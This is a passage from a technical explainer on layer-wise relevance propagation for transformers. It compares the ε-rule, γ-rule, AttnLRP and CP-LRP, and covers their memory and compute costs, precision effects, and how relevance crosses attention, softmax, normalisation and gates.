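The softmax between the two products needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for it matches the ordinary gradient, which the fused step already computes. CP-LRP should also work with the fused step. The attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so stopping the gradient at both is equivalent to holding the weights constant.

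Without a table, however, the program can't output the relevance of individual attention weights. It also can't use a different rule for the softmax, such as the positive-only rule that Achtibat and colleagues tried on image transformers. Doing either requires going back to plain attention, with its higher memory use.

The two techniques work well together. The table below gives the example model's activation memory, counting one set of attention tables where the program keeps any. The last column is for a model of the same shape that accepts longer inputs.

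| | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 3.3 GB | 57 GB | 2,400 GB |
| Fused attention only | 2.8 GB | 22 GB | 178 GB |
| Checkpoint at every block only | 0.24 GB | 2.8 GB | 83 GB |
| Both | 0.22 GB | 1.8 GB | 14 GB |

At 4,096 tokens, checkpointing provides nearly all of the memory saving, and fused attention saves only 1 GB more. At 32,768 tokens, neither alone is enough to fit the pass on an 80 GB GPU. With both, the activations and the 13.5 GB of weights take about 28 GB, plus some working space for the relevance itself.

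### Fewer bits per number

Storing each number in fewer bits also saves memory, but unlike checkpointing it can change the result. Achtibat and colleagues ran all their computations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that prevents overflow by covering a much wider range than the standard one. It is less precise, though, and keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

That could matter for LRP, because the ε-rule divides by sums that may be small. Suppose a residual connection adds 100 and −99.7. The sum is 0.3, and the first term should receive 333 times the relevance of the sum. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so −99.7 becomes −99.5, the sum becomes 0.5, and the first term receives 200 times the relevance. The second term receives −199 times the relevance, so the two still add up to the relevance of the sum, and a conservation check would not detect the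 error.

Lower precision seems to have little effect in practice, at least on the relevance of input tokens. Arras and colleagues used 64-bit numbers for most of their grammar tests and bfloat16 for Llama 3.2 3B, and they report that precision had almost no impact on the scores. Most of their measures depend only on the order or sign of the relevances, which small errors rarely change, but one measure, the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the verb's subject, does depend on their size. Their way of computing relevance from gradients avoids dividing by the sums in linear layers, so a program that applies the ε-rule directly might be more sensitive to precision. They didn't report a similar check for individual neurons.

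Quantisation stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, the example model's weights shrink from 13.5 GB to about 3.4 GB. The activations stay the same size, so this helps most with large models and short inputs. Achtibat and colleagues stored the linear weights of Mixtral 8x7b in 4 bits and computed in bfloat16. AttnLRP still did well on the question-answering test, so 4-bit weights don't ruin its explanations, but there was no 16-bit run for comparison. They described the effect of quantisation on relevance as an open problem. LXT supports 4-bit models and recommends accumulating relevance in bfloat16 to prevent numerical errors. Its example code converts to 32 bits for the final sum over each token's embedding.

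Rounding the weights also changes the model, and the new model may reach the same answers differently. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, looked for this in five image classifiers, which they trained further to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. They explained each classifier at full precision and again with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. One of their methods, Grad-CAM, weights the features in a late layer by gradients. The other, LIME, alters the image many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. The table gives the average correlation with the full-precision explanation:

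| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that a classifier's accuracy does not reliably show whether its explanations have been preserved. Some of the drop under LIME may be noise from its random alterations, but there was also a drop under Grad-CAM, which has no such randomness. The study covers neither LRP nor language models, so its numbers don't apply directly to them. The large differences between architectures still suggest that the result of a check on one language model may not hold for another.

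How much this matters depends on which model the user wants to understand. If the user runs the 4-bit model, it is the right one to explain. The risk arises when someone explains a 4-bit copy only to save memory and then applies the result to the 16-bit original.

### Several GPUs

A model that is still too large for one GPU can be split across several, each holding the weights and stored activations of a group of consecutive blocks. Little data moves between the GPUs. In the example at 4,096 tokens, one 34 MB hidden state crosses each boundary on the way forward, and relevances or gradients of the same total size cross it on the way back. However, the GPUs mostly work one at a time, so the split does not make a single explanation faster.

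LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* loads the 4-bit Mixtral, which needs about 30 GB, with a setting that automatically places the layers on the available devices. Achtibat and colleagues ran their benchmarks on four GPUs with 40 GB each, or 160 GB in total. At 16 bits, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, leaving 20 GB for activations and everything else. This helps explain why their run on Llama 2 70B exceeded the available memory even with checkpointing.

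## What do the costlier rules for linear layers gain?

The time and memory estimates so far assume the ε-rule, which needs one matrix product per linear layer in the backward pass. The γ-rule and the positive-only rule need more. Users of image models accept the extra computation because the ε-rule often gives noisy heatmaps, with strong positive and negative relevance scattered over neighbouring pixels.

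### Why the ε-rule is noisy

The noise comes from the gradient. The match between the ε-rule and gradient × input, which the first section showed on a small network, holds with ε = 0 in any network made of linear layers and ReLUs. To see why, let cᵢ be a unit's relevance divided by its activation. Dividing the rule by xᵢ gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Rⱼ/zⱼ

If unit j is active, ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so its activation is zⱼ and Rⱼ/zⱼ is just cⱼ. If unit j is inactive, its activation is 0, it contributed nothing to the layer above, and its relevance is 0. So

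cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼcⱼ, summed over the active units j

The chain rule gives the same formula for gradients. Both calculations start from 1 at the output, so c is the gradient in every layer and Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Biases don't change this result, because zⱼ includes them; they only affect whether the relevances add up to the target. In a transformer the match is not exact, because smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation follow other rules. The ε-rule still multiplies by the same weight matrices as the gradient.

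Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how depth affects gradients. They built networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next. They call this effect gradient shattering.

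Their proof relies on counting active units. Suppose each input activates half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both of two inputs. Then only half of the units that carry one input's gradient also carry the other's, so the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. A residual connection adds a path that both inputs share. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, so the correlation is multiplied by 3/4. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from many examples, slows the decay of the correlation in a residual network to about 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

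| Layers | Plain network | Residual | Residual with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The results also concern gradients at different inputs, whereas noise in a heatmap is erratic variation across the pixels of a single input. Achtibat and colleagues still attribute the noise in heatmaps to shattering. There is also direct evidence of unstable gradients in a trained vision transformer, for which *Playing the Network Backward* measured how much an explanation can change when the image changes slightly. Plain gradients scored 1.29 and the γ-rule 0.30, where a lower score means a more stable explanation.

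### Giving extra weight to one sign

The γ-rule reduces the noise by boosting the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's sum. Write zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to unit j, and let a superscript + keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. For a unit with a positive sum,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣₖzₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

For a unit with a negative sum, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. As γ grows, the boosted terms outweigh everything else, and for units with positive sums the formula becomes the positive-only rule:

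Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ ] · Rⱼ

In the small network from the first section, the inputs were 2 and 1, and the hidden units had relevances of 3 and 4. The contributions to h₁ were 2 and −1. With γ = 1, they become 4 and −1, which sum to 3. So x₁ receives 4/3 of h₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1/3 of it. Both contributions to h₂ were 2, so each input still receives half of h₂'s relevance.

| Rule | h₁ to x₁, x₂ | h₂ to x₁, x₂ | Input relevance |
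|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 6, −3 | 2, 2 | 8, −1 |
| γ = 1 | 4, −1 | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Positive-only | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 2 |

All three explanations sum to 7, but both costlier rules assign positive relevance to x₂, although removing it raises the output. A small γ is enough to remove its negative relevance. The relevance of x₂ is 2 − 3/(1 + 2γ), which reaches 0 at γ = 0.25, the default value in Zennit, a widely used software library for LRP. The faithfulness score is the same for all three rules because they all rank x₁ above x₂.

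In return, the rules limit how much relevance can grow on its way down. Let P be the sum of a unit's positive contributions and N the size of its negative ones, with P greater than N and no bias. Under the ε-rule, the absolute values of the relevances that the unit hands down add up to

(P + N)/(P − N)

times its own relevance. This ratio has no upper limit. Under the γ-rule, (1 + γ)P replaces P, and the ratio always stays below (2 + γ)/γ. That is 41 for γ = 0.05, 9 for γ = 0.25 and 3 for γ = 1. Under the positive-only rule it is always 1. For the sum of 100 and −99.7 from the section on memory, the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 gives the two inputs 4.9 and −3.9 times the unit's relevance, instead of 333 and −332 times.

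A larger ε also damps units whose contributions nearly cancel and requires no extra computation, but it absorbs more relevance. Zennit's documentation notes that people sometimes use ε for more than numerical stability.

### Counting the matrix products

A rule that changes the weights needs new denominators, unlike the ε-rule. In the general formula in Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, a function ρ modifies the weights. If all inputs and outputs are zero or positive, as between ReLU layers, the γ-rule needs only one set of modified weights, W + γW⁺. One product with these weights gives the denominators, and a second passes the relevance to the layer below.

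Transformers need the signed form because the inputs to their linear layers can be negative. A contribution is positive when the input and weight have the same sign, so the program splits both by sign. Units with positive sums need two products for their denominators, one each for the positive and negative inputs, and units with negative sums need two more. The backward step uses the same four combinations, so a direct implementation takes eight products.

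Two shortcuts reduce the count. Since the positive and negative contributions add up to a sum that the forward pass already computed, the program can find one total by subtracting the other, which saves two products and leaves six. It can also work with absolute values. The product of |x| and |W| gives P + N, and the known sum gives P − N, so one product is enough for all the denominators. On the way back,

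Rᵢ = (1 + γ/2) · xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + (γ/2) · |xᵢ| · Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| · |sⱼ|·sign(Rⱼ)

where sⱼ is Rⱼ divided by its denominator. This takes two more products.

| Rule | For the denominators | For the backward step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| γ-rule, nothing negative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| γ-rule, signed, direct | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| γ-rule, signed, reusing the known sum | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| γ-rule, signed, with absolute values | 1 | 2 | 3 |

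Library code tends to implement these rules directly. Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* describes each LRP rule as a set of K modified inputs paired with K modified sets of weights. The code of tdhook, a library that adapts rules from Zennit and LXT, has no γ-rule, but its αβ-rule has the same structure. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately among positive contributions, with weight α, and negative ones, with weight −β. It runs the layer four extra times in the forward pass and computes four products in the backward pass. For the positive-only rule, where α = 1 and β = 0, tdhook still computes all eight products, then multiplies half of the results by 0.

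The αβ-rule also takes more memory in tdhook. The ε-rule stores a layer's input and output for the backward pass, while the αβ-rule stores two versions of the input and four of the output. That is three times as many numbers if the input and output are the same size. Moving the extra forward products into the backward pass would avoid this, and a comment in the code lists this change as still to do.

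Measured times roughly match the count. Gradients need one forward and one backward product per layer, and a γ-rule with eight extra products needs nine in total, or 4.5 times as many. *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.02 seconds per image for gradients on a vision transformer, 0.08 for the γ-rule and 0.10 for AttnLRP, which used the γ-rule in some layers. These times are rounded and include other work, so they can't be used to distinguish a rule with eight products from one with six.

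### Results on images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Achtibat and colleagues tested three of them on 3,200 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ViT-B-16 has 12 blocks, the two larger models have 24, and the last number in each name is the width of a patch in pixels. The scores are faithfulness scores from removing pixels:

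| Model | CP-LRP, ε-rule | CP-LRP, γ-rule | AttnLRP, ε-rule | AttnLRP, γ-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 2.79 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | not reported | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | not reported | 6.06 |

On these models, the choice between ε and γ matters far more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The standard errors are at most 0.05, so chance can't explain the gains. The published entry for AttnLRP with the ε-rule contains an error. The printed averages of the two removal curves give −2.80, so the reported 2.79 is right only if the two averages were swapped.

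The curves for CP-LRP on ViT-B-16 show where the improvement comes from:

| | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| ε-rule | 2.45 | 4.98 |
| γ-rule | 1.53 | 7.59 |

The ε-rule was good at finding pixels that matter but hardly better than chance at finding pixels that don't. About three quarters of the γ-rule's gain came from this second task. The ε-rule probably did poorly on it because noise gives some pixels on the object strongly negative relevance, so they are removed early when the least relevant pixels go first.

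The "γ-rule" columns mix the γ-rule with the ε-rule. Achtibat and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0.25 in the convolution that reads the patches, γ = 0.05 in the feed-forward layers, and the ε-rule in all the linear layers of the attention module. For the linear layer at the attention output, the ε-rule clearly beat every γ they tried, so a costlier rule can make the explanation worse in some layers.

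Depth alone doesn't explain the pattern. The γ-rule multiplied the score by 2.4 on the 12-block model but only by 1.4 and 1.5 on the 24-block models, where shattering should be worse. The pixel-removal tests in *Playing the Network Backward* show a similar mismatch in older image networks. The ε-rule did better on VGG-16, a plain network in which gradients should shatter fastest, and the γ-rule did better on ResNet-50, which has residual connections and batch normalisation. These results don't contradict the theory of Balduzzi and colleagues, because the networks are trained, but they show that the theory is a poor guide to which rule a model needs.

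### Language models

Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in their explanations of language models. Relevance was concentrated on a few tokens, and they kept the ε-rule in every linear layer. They suggest that the discrete nature of text makes these models more robust. Another possible reason is that a token's relevance in Llama 2 7B is the sum of 4,096 numbers, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, while a pixel has only three colour values to sum. If that is the reason, the relevance of single neurons inside a language model could still be noisy.

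The decision to use the ε-rule instead of the γ-rule for language models is based on how the explanations look and on the ε-rule's own good scores, because no scores were reported for the γ-rule on these models. Using the ε-rule saves a lot of computation. In the example model from the earlier sections, the feed-forward layers hold 4.33 billion weights, and one product with all of them takes 4.4 trillion operations at 512 tokens. Using the signed γ-rule in these layers would increase the computation for an explanation from 14 trillion operations to 45 trillion with eight products per layer, or to 23 trillion with three.

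### The cost of choosing γ

The operation counts don't include the search for a good γ. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues proposed choosing the rules by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list and keeping the best. Achtibat and colleagues call this search computationally highly demanding. Their plots compare five options for convolutions, five for feed-forward layers, five for the inputs to attention, four for its output and three for the softmax. Trying every combination would take 1,500 runs.

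Scoring a run takes more computation than producing its explanations. A removal test with 100 steps in each order needs about 200 forward passes per image, while an explanation takes the equivalent of a few. With 50 images, 1,500 runs would take 15 million forward passes. These are needed only once per model, so they matter much less to someone who will explain millions of images than to someone who wants to explain ten.

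*Playing the Network Backward* used a smaller search. It tried 2,021 configurations across all of its methods on a validation set with one image for each of 50 classes, then scored the best configurations on 565 other images.

A γ chosen for one model may not suit another. Achtibat and colleagues say that γ has to suit both the model and the dataset, and they don't guarantee that their values will work for other models. Even on one model, good values can differ widely between combinations of rules. On ViT-B-16, *Playing the Network Backward* selected γ = 2 for a plain γ-rule and the original values of 0.25 and 0.05 for AttnLRP. Both explanations scored 0.644 for placing relevance on the labelled object, and each did better on some of the removal tests.

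### Do the explanations depend on the target?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that explanations without negative relevance can lose their connection to the output they are supposed to explain. This is a more serious problem than a wrong sign on one input.

Each layer's propagation rule multiplies the relevances above the layer by a matrix to get the relevances below it. Under the positive-only rule, no entry of this matrix is negative. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 3/4 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/4 to the other. One class starts with relevances (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the difference between the classes halves with every layer. After ten layers, both classes have almost exactly (0.5, 0.5).

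Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which determine the class, can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. With convolutional layers, the product converges more slowly because each unit receives input from only part of the image.

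With negative shares, the difference between the two classes can survive. If each unit passes 2 times its relevance straight down and −1 times its relevance to the other unit, the gap between the classes triples with every layer, but so does any small error. The negative contributions that make the ε-rule noisy also keep its explanations specific to the target.

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images:

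- They explained the correct class and a random one. Under the methods that converge, the two heatmaps were almost identical.
- They replaced the model's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The same methods still produced similar heatmaps.
- They started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured how closely the results lined up. Apart from the ε-rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input, every method reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 on some network.

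DeepLIFT also converged when it was altered so that positive and negative relevance could no longer influence each other. This is good evidence that mixing the signs prevents convergence. But having some negative entries is not enough, because the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has them and still converged. Much larger values of α and β avoided convergence but produced noisy heatmaps.

Mixing rules helps only partly. With the ε-rule in the final fully connected layers and positive-only or αβ-rules in the convolutions, heatmaps for VGG-16 did respond to random weights, but mostly through changes in brightness from region to region. The details within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture didn't solve the problem. Subtracting the heatmap for all other classes makes the result more specific, but Sixt and colleagues find that the underlying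 convergence remains.

They didn't test the γ-rule. Its matrices contain negative entries for any finite γ, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the values of 0.05 and 0.25 that Achtibat and colleagues use are far from the positive-only limit. The faithfulness scores don't establish whether the rule's heatmaps depend on the class either. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that highlights the object regardless of the class can still score well.

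*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts this observation but interprets it differently. It argues that these heatmaps show which input information a decision used, rather than scoring the inputs. Two classes could then share a heatmap because the network uses the same edges for both. Such a heatmap may be enough to tell whether a classifier uses the animal or the background, but it doesn't help explain why the model chose "cat" over "dog". This interpretation also abandons the definition of relevance as a share of the target.

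In 2023, Binder and colleagues published a critique of checks that randomise a network from the top down. A method that returned fresh noise every time would pass such a check. LRP could also wrongly fail it, because LRP multiplies by the input, which stays the same when the weights are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* repeated the check and found that even the ε-rule kept some structure on VGG-16, with a rank correlation of 0.34 between heatmaps before and after randomisation. On ViT-B-16, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 kept the most structure of any method, with a correlation of 0.45.

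The same paper also compared the backward calculations directly, by treating relevance as flowing along paths through the network and measuring how much the distribution over paths changed. The distribution changed sharply as soon as the last layer had random weights, even where the heatmaps still looked alike. So the backward pass responds to the later layers, but much of that response disappears when the paths are added up into pixels. The paper doesn't present this as a defence of the heatmaps and leaves the original criticism in place. Anyone who uses the γ-rule can run a direct check with little computation, by explaining a second class on the same image and comparing the two results. This takes one more relevance pass if the program keeps the stored activations.

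## How does relevance cross attention, gates and normalisation, and what does skipping them save?

The ε-rule and its more compute-intensive variants handle linear layers, whose weights are fixed. Attention, gates and normalisation multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input. AttnLRP propagates relevance to most of these quantities. CP-LRP treats more of them as constants, so it computes less but misses the input's influence through those it holds constant.

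### Products of two activations

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. The ε-rule is defined for an input multiplied by a fixed weight, and either factor could be treated as the input. If a program applies the rule to each factor in turn, both receive the full 2, and the total relevance doubles to 4.

| Rule | To the attention weight (0.5) | To the value (4) | Total |
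|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule on both factors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half rule (AttnLRP) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention weight constant (CP-LRP) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling occurs in the matrix products of attention. To their knowledge, the first application of LRP to attention, by Ding and colleagues in 2017, had this flaw. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) rescales the relevances afterwards to restore the total. In this example, rescaling would also give 1 and 1.

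Achtibat and colleagues derive the half rule in two ways. The first linearises the product, which is 2 here. Each factor times its derivative equals the whole product, so the two terms add up to 4, and a constant of −2 makes up the difference. Sharing that constant equally leaves 1 for each factor. The second uses Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over both orders of switching the factors on from 0. The product stays at 0 until both factors are on, so each factor gets 2 when it is switched on last and 0 when it is switched on first, an average of 1.

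In attention, the output for token j is a sum over the tokens i that it attends to. Write Aⱼᵢ for the attention weights, Vᵢₚ for the p-th number in the value of token i, and Oⱼₚ for the output. AttnLRP divides each output's relevance among the terms of the sum with the ε-rule, then halves each term's share:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

When more than two quantities are multiplied, the relevances from the half rule depend on how the program groups them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the program computes (2 · 3) · 4, the factors receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same either way, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24. An equal three-way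 split would give each factor 8, but a program that multiplies in pairs never produces that split.

Standard attention has a softmax between its two matrix products, so software can't regroup them freely. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the choice of grouping affects relevance more directly. You et al. built two small linear-attention networks for recognising handwritten digits that differed only in this grouping, and the networks' relevances did not fully agree.

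CP-LRP avoids splitting relevance between the two factors by assigning all of it to one. Arras and colleagues call this the signal-take-all rule and trace it to earlier work on recurrent networks. The rule treats the factor that receives the relevance as the signal and the other as a gate that only controls how much of the signal gets through. The signal has to be chosen, and in attention it is the value.

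### The softmax

Under AttnLRP, the relevance of the attention weights continues down to the queries and keys. First it has to cross the softmax, which turns comparison scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ that sum to 1. If R′ᵢ is the relevance of a weight, the score below it receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢΣⱼR′ⱼ)

Softmax turns attention scores of 2 and 0 into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 · (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to a bias term and never reaches the inputs.

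Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by noting that when every score is 0, a softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, which can't be attributed to any score. Arras and colleagues agree that the rule, which matches the ordinary gradient, doesn't preserve total relevance, and they compare the lost relevance to what the bias of a linear layer absorbs.

The amount of relevance that gets through depends on how concentrated the attention is. With scores of 10 and 0, the first weight is almost exactly 1, its gradient is almost 0, and only 0.0005 of its relevance gets through. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this matters less inside attention, because the half rule has already sent half the relevance to the values. If someone explains a probability at the model's output instead of a logit, there is no second path, and nearly all the relevance can be lost.

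Adding the same constant to every score also changes the relevances, even though it doesn't affect the attention weights or the model's output. For example, adding 10 to both scores changes the relevances from 0.24 and 0 to 1.43 and −1.19, though their sum is still 0.24.

You et al. object to sending relevance through the softmax for two reasons. First, they argue that LRP may credit inputs for the equal weights that a softmax produces by default. This concern seems weaker for AttnLRP's rule, which gives no relevance to a score of exactly 0. Second, they argue that a linear approximation of the softmax fails when scores are large but similar. For example, if two scores are both 10 and the first weight has a relevance of 1, AttnLRP's rule assigns the scores relevances of 5 and −5. Setting the first score to 0 would reduce the first weight from 0.5 to almost 0, which removes a contribution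 of about 1. The rule therefore credits the first score with about five times its effect.

### What CP-LRP leaves out

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, introduced CP-LRP after finding that gradient × input does not conserve relevance in attention. A token affects the attention output both through its content and through the weights, because the scores depend on the tokens too. Under a simplifying assumption about averages, they show that

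total relevance of the inputs = total relevance of the outputs + 2Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the comparison scores and the token embeddings, and yⱼ is the output for token j. Since the scores are computed from the embeddings, the covariance is rarely zero, and some attention heads count for too much or too little in the explanation.

Their solution treats the attention weights pᵢⱼ as the fixed weights of a linear layer, so the ordinary rule for linear layers applies:

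Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖxₖpₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Relevance stops at the attention weights, and the queries and keys receive none.

An attention head that uses single numbers instead of lists shows the difference. The query is 2, the keys of two tokens are 1 and 0, and their values are 4 and 0. The scores are again 2 and 0, so the first token's attention weight is 0.88 and the output is 0.88 · 4 = 3.52. The relevance of the output is also 3.52.

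| | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Key of the first token | 0.21 | 0 |
| Query | 0.21 | 0 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 1.34 | 0 |
| Total | 3.52 | 3.52 |

With AttnLRP, the query, keys and values together receive a relevance of only 2.18. The zero-bias test from the first section therefore works for CP-LRP but not for AttnLRP, because the softmax's bias cannot be switched off.

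CP-LRP explains the output given where the model attended, not why it attended there. *Playing the Network Backward* describes its own attention rule the same way, and lists DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, among the methods that hold the attention weights fixed. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position before the verb. CP-LRP can credit "keys" for that information, but not whatever made the head attend to "keys" rather than "cabinet". A word whose only effect is to redirect attention gets no relevance through that head. Researchers can't use CP-LRP to study individual queries and keys.

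### Softmax rules that fail

Several earlier rules kept total relevance exact by preventing the softmax from absorbing any of it. The simplest is the identity rule, which passes all of each attention weight's relevance to the corresponding score.

The identity rule is safe for activation functions such as GELU and SiLU because they map 0 to 0, and an output of 0 has no relevance to pass on. A softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight, so relevance can land on a score that is 0 or close to it. The rule for the operation that computed the score then divides by it. For example, if a score of 0.001 is the sum of 3 and −2.999 and has a relevance of 0.1, the two terms receive relevances of 300 and −299.9.

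Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a different rule. They linearised the softmax around 0 and divided the constant part f(0) equally among the n scores, so that score i contributes

f(0)/n + xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A score of 0 still receives a share of the constant, which leads to the same division by almost nothing.

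Achtibat and colleagues tried both rules on Llama 2 7B with a question about a Wikipedia passage on Mount Everest. The relevances from AttnLRP and CP-LRP lay between −4 and 4. With either of the other rules, they reached about ±10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. This can happen without a large error in any single block, because relevance that triples in each of the model's 32 blocks grows by a factor of about 2 · 10¹⁵.

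In this experiment, AttnLRP's rules handled every layer except the softmax. Voita and colleagues used the positive-only rule in their linear layers, which never gives the parts of a sum more relevance than the whole, so their translation models may have avoided the worst of the problem. However, Achtibat and colleagues did see instabilities with earlier LRP variants in preliminary tests. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) still applies the identity rule to the softmax. Anyone who does the same should at least check the largest relevance in each layer, since an explosion is easy to see.

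Leaving the constant out of the linearisation causes a different error, a sign flip that Achtibat and colleagues warn about. For example, with scores of 2 and 0, raising the first score reduces the second weight. If the second weight has a relevance of 1, AttnLRP therefore gives the first score −1.76. Without the constant, the linear terms have to account for the entire weight, so the first score receives +1.

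The positive-only softmax rule they tried on image models takes more computation than the standard rule. For users who care most about efficiency, they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does.

### Normalisation

AttnLRP and CP-LRP treat normalisation in the same way. Doubling all of a token's numbers leaves the normalised numbers unchanged, because the overall size used to normalise them doubles too. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero. Gradient × input, summed over the token, measures the effect of this scaling, so it is also zero.

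Ali and colleagues derive how much of the total survives:

ΣᵢRᵢ = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) · ΣⱼR′ⱼ

Here R′ⱼ is the relevance after normalisation, Var is the variance of the numbers, and ε is the small constant in the normalisation formula, not the one in the ε-rule. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a millionth of the total relevance remains.

Gradient × input can give the individual inputs to a normalisation layer nonzero relevance even though their total is zero. Suppose a token's activations are 3 and 4, and normalisation divides both by their root mean square, 3.54. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the inputs get 0.64 and −0.64, which cancel. In models such as Llama 2, the last normalisation is on the only path between the blocks and the logits, so the total relevance cancels near the start of the backward pass.

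Holding the divisor constant fixes this. The division becomes multiplication by a fixed number, so each input affects only one output and the relevance passes through unchanged. In the example, the first number receives 1 and the second 0. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule by linearising around an input of 0 instead of the actual input.

LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the token's numbers. This step is linear, so the ε-rule can handle it. RMSNorm, the simpler type used in Llama 2, has no such step, so a program can skip the layer and save a little computation.

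It also ignores the second number's influence on the first output. Raising the second number from 4 to 8 would shrink the first output from 0.85 to 0.50, but the second number gets no relevance for that output. No practical rule that credits this influence and keeps the total relevance unchanged has come into general use for transformers.

### Gates and expert routing

The gated feed-forward layers in Llama 2 compute

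SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. A third matrix then brings the result back to the model's width. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Suppose that one number in W₁x is 2 and the matching number in W₂x is 3. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, and the product is 5.28.

If the product's relevance is also 5.28, AttnLRP gives 2.64 to each side. The gate's share passes through SiLU unchanged. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by analogy, treating the gate as a constant so that the other side receives the full 5.28.

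Two papers that report results for "LRP" may have used different methods, even when both hold attention weights constant. Jafari and colleagues hold attention weights and normalisation constant but use the half rule for gates, to prevent relevance from doubling. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations of CP-LRP had no rule for activation functions and used ordinary gradients instead. For a SiLU input of 2, the ordinary gradient would increase the relevance by 24%.

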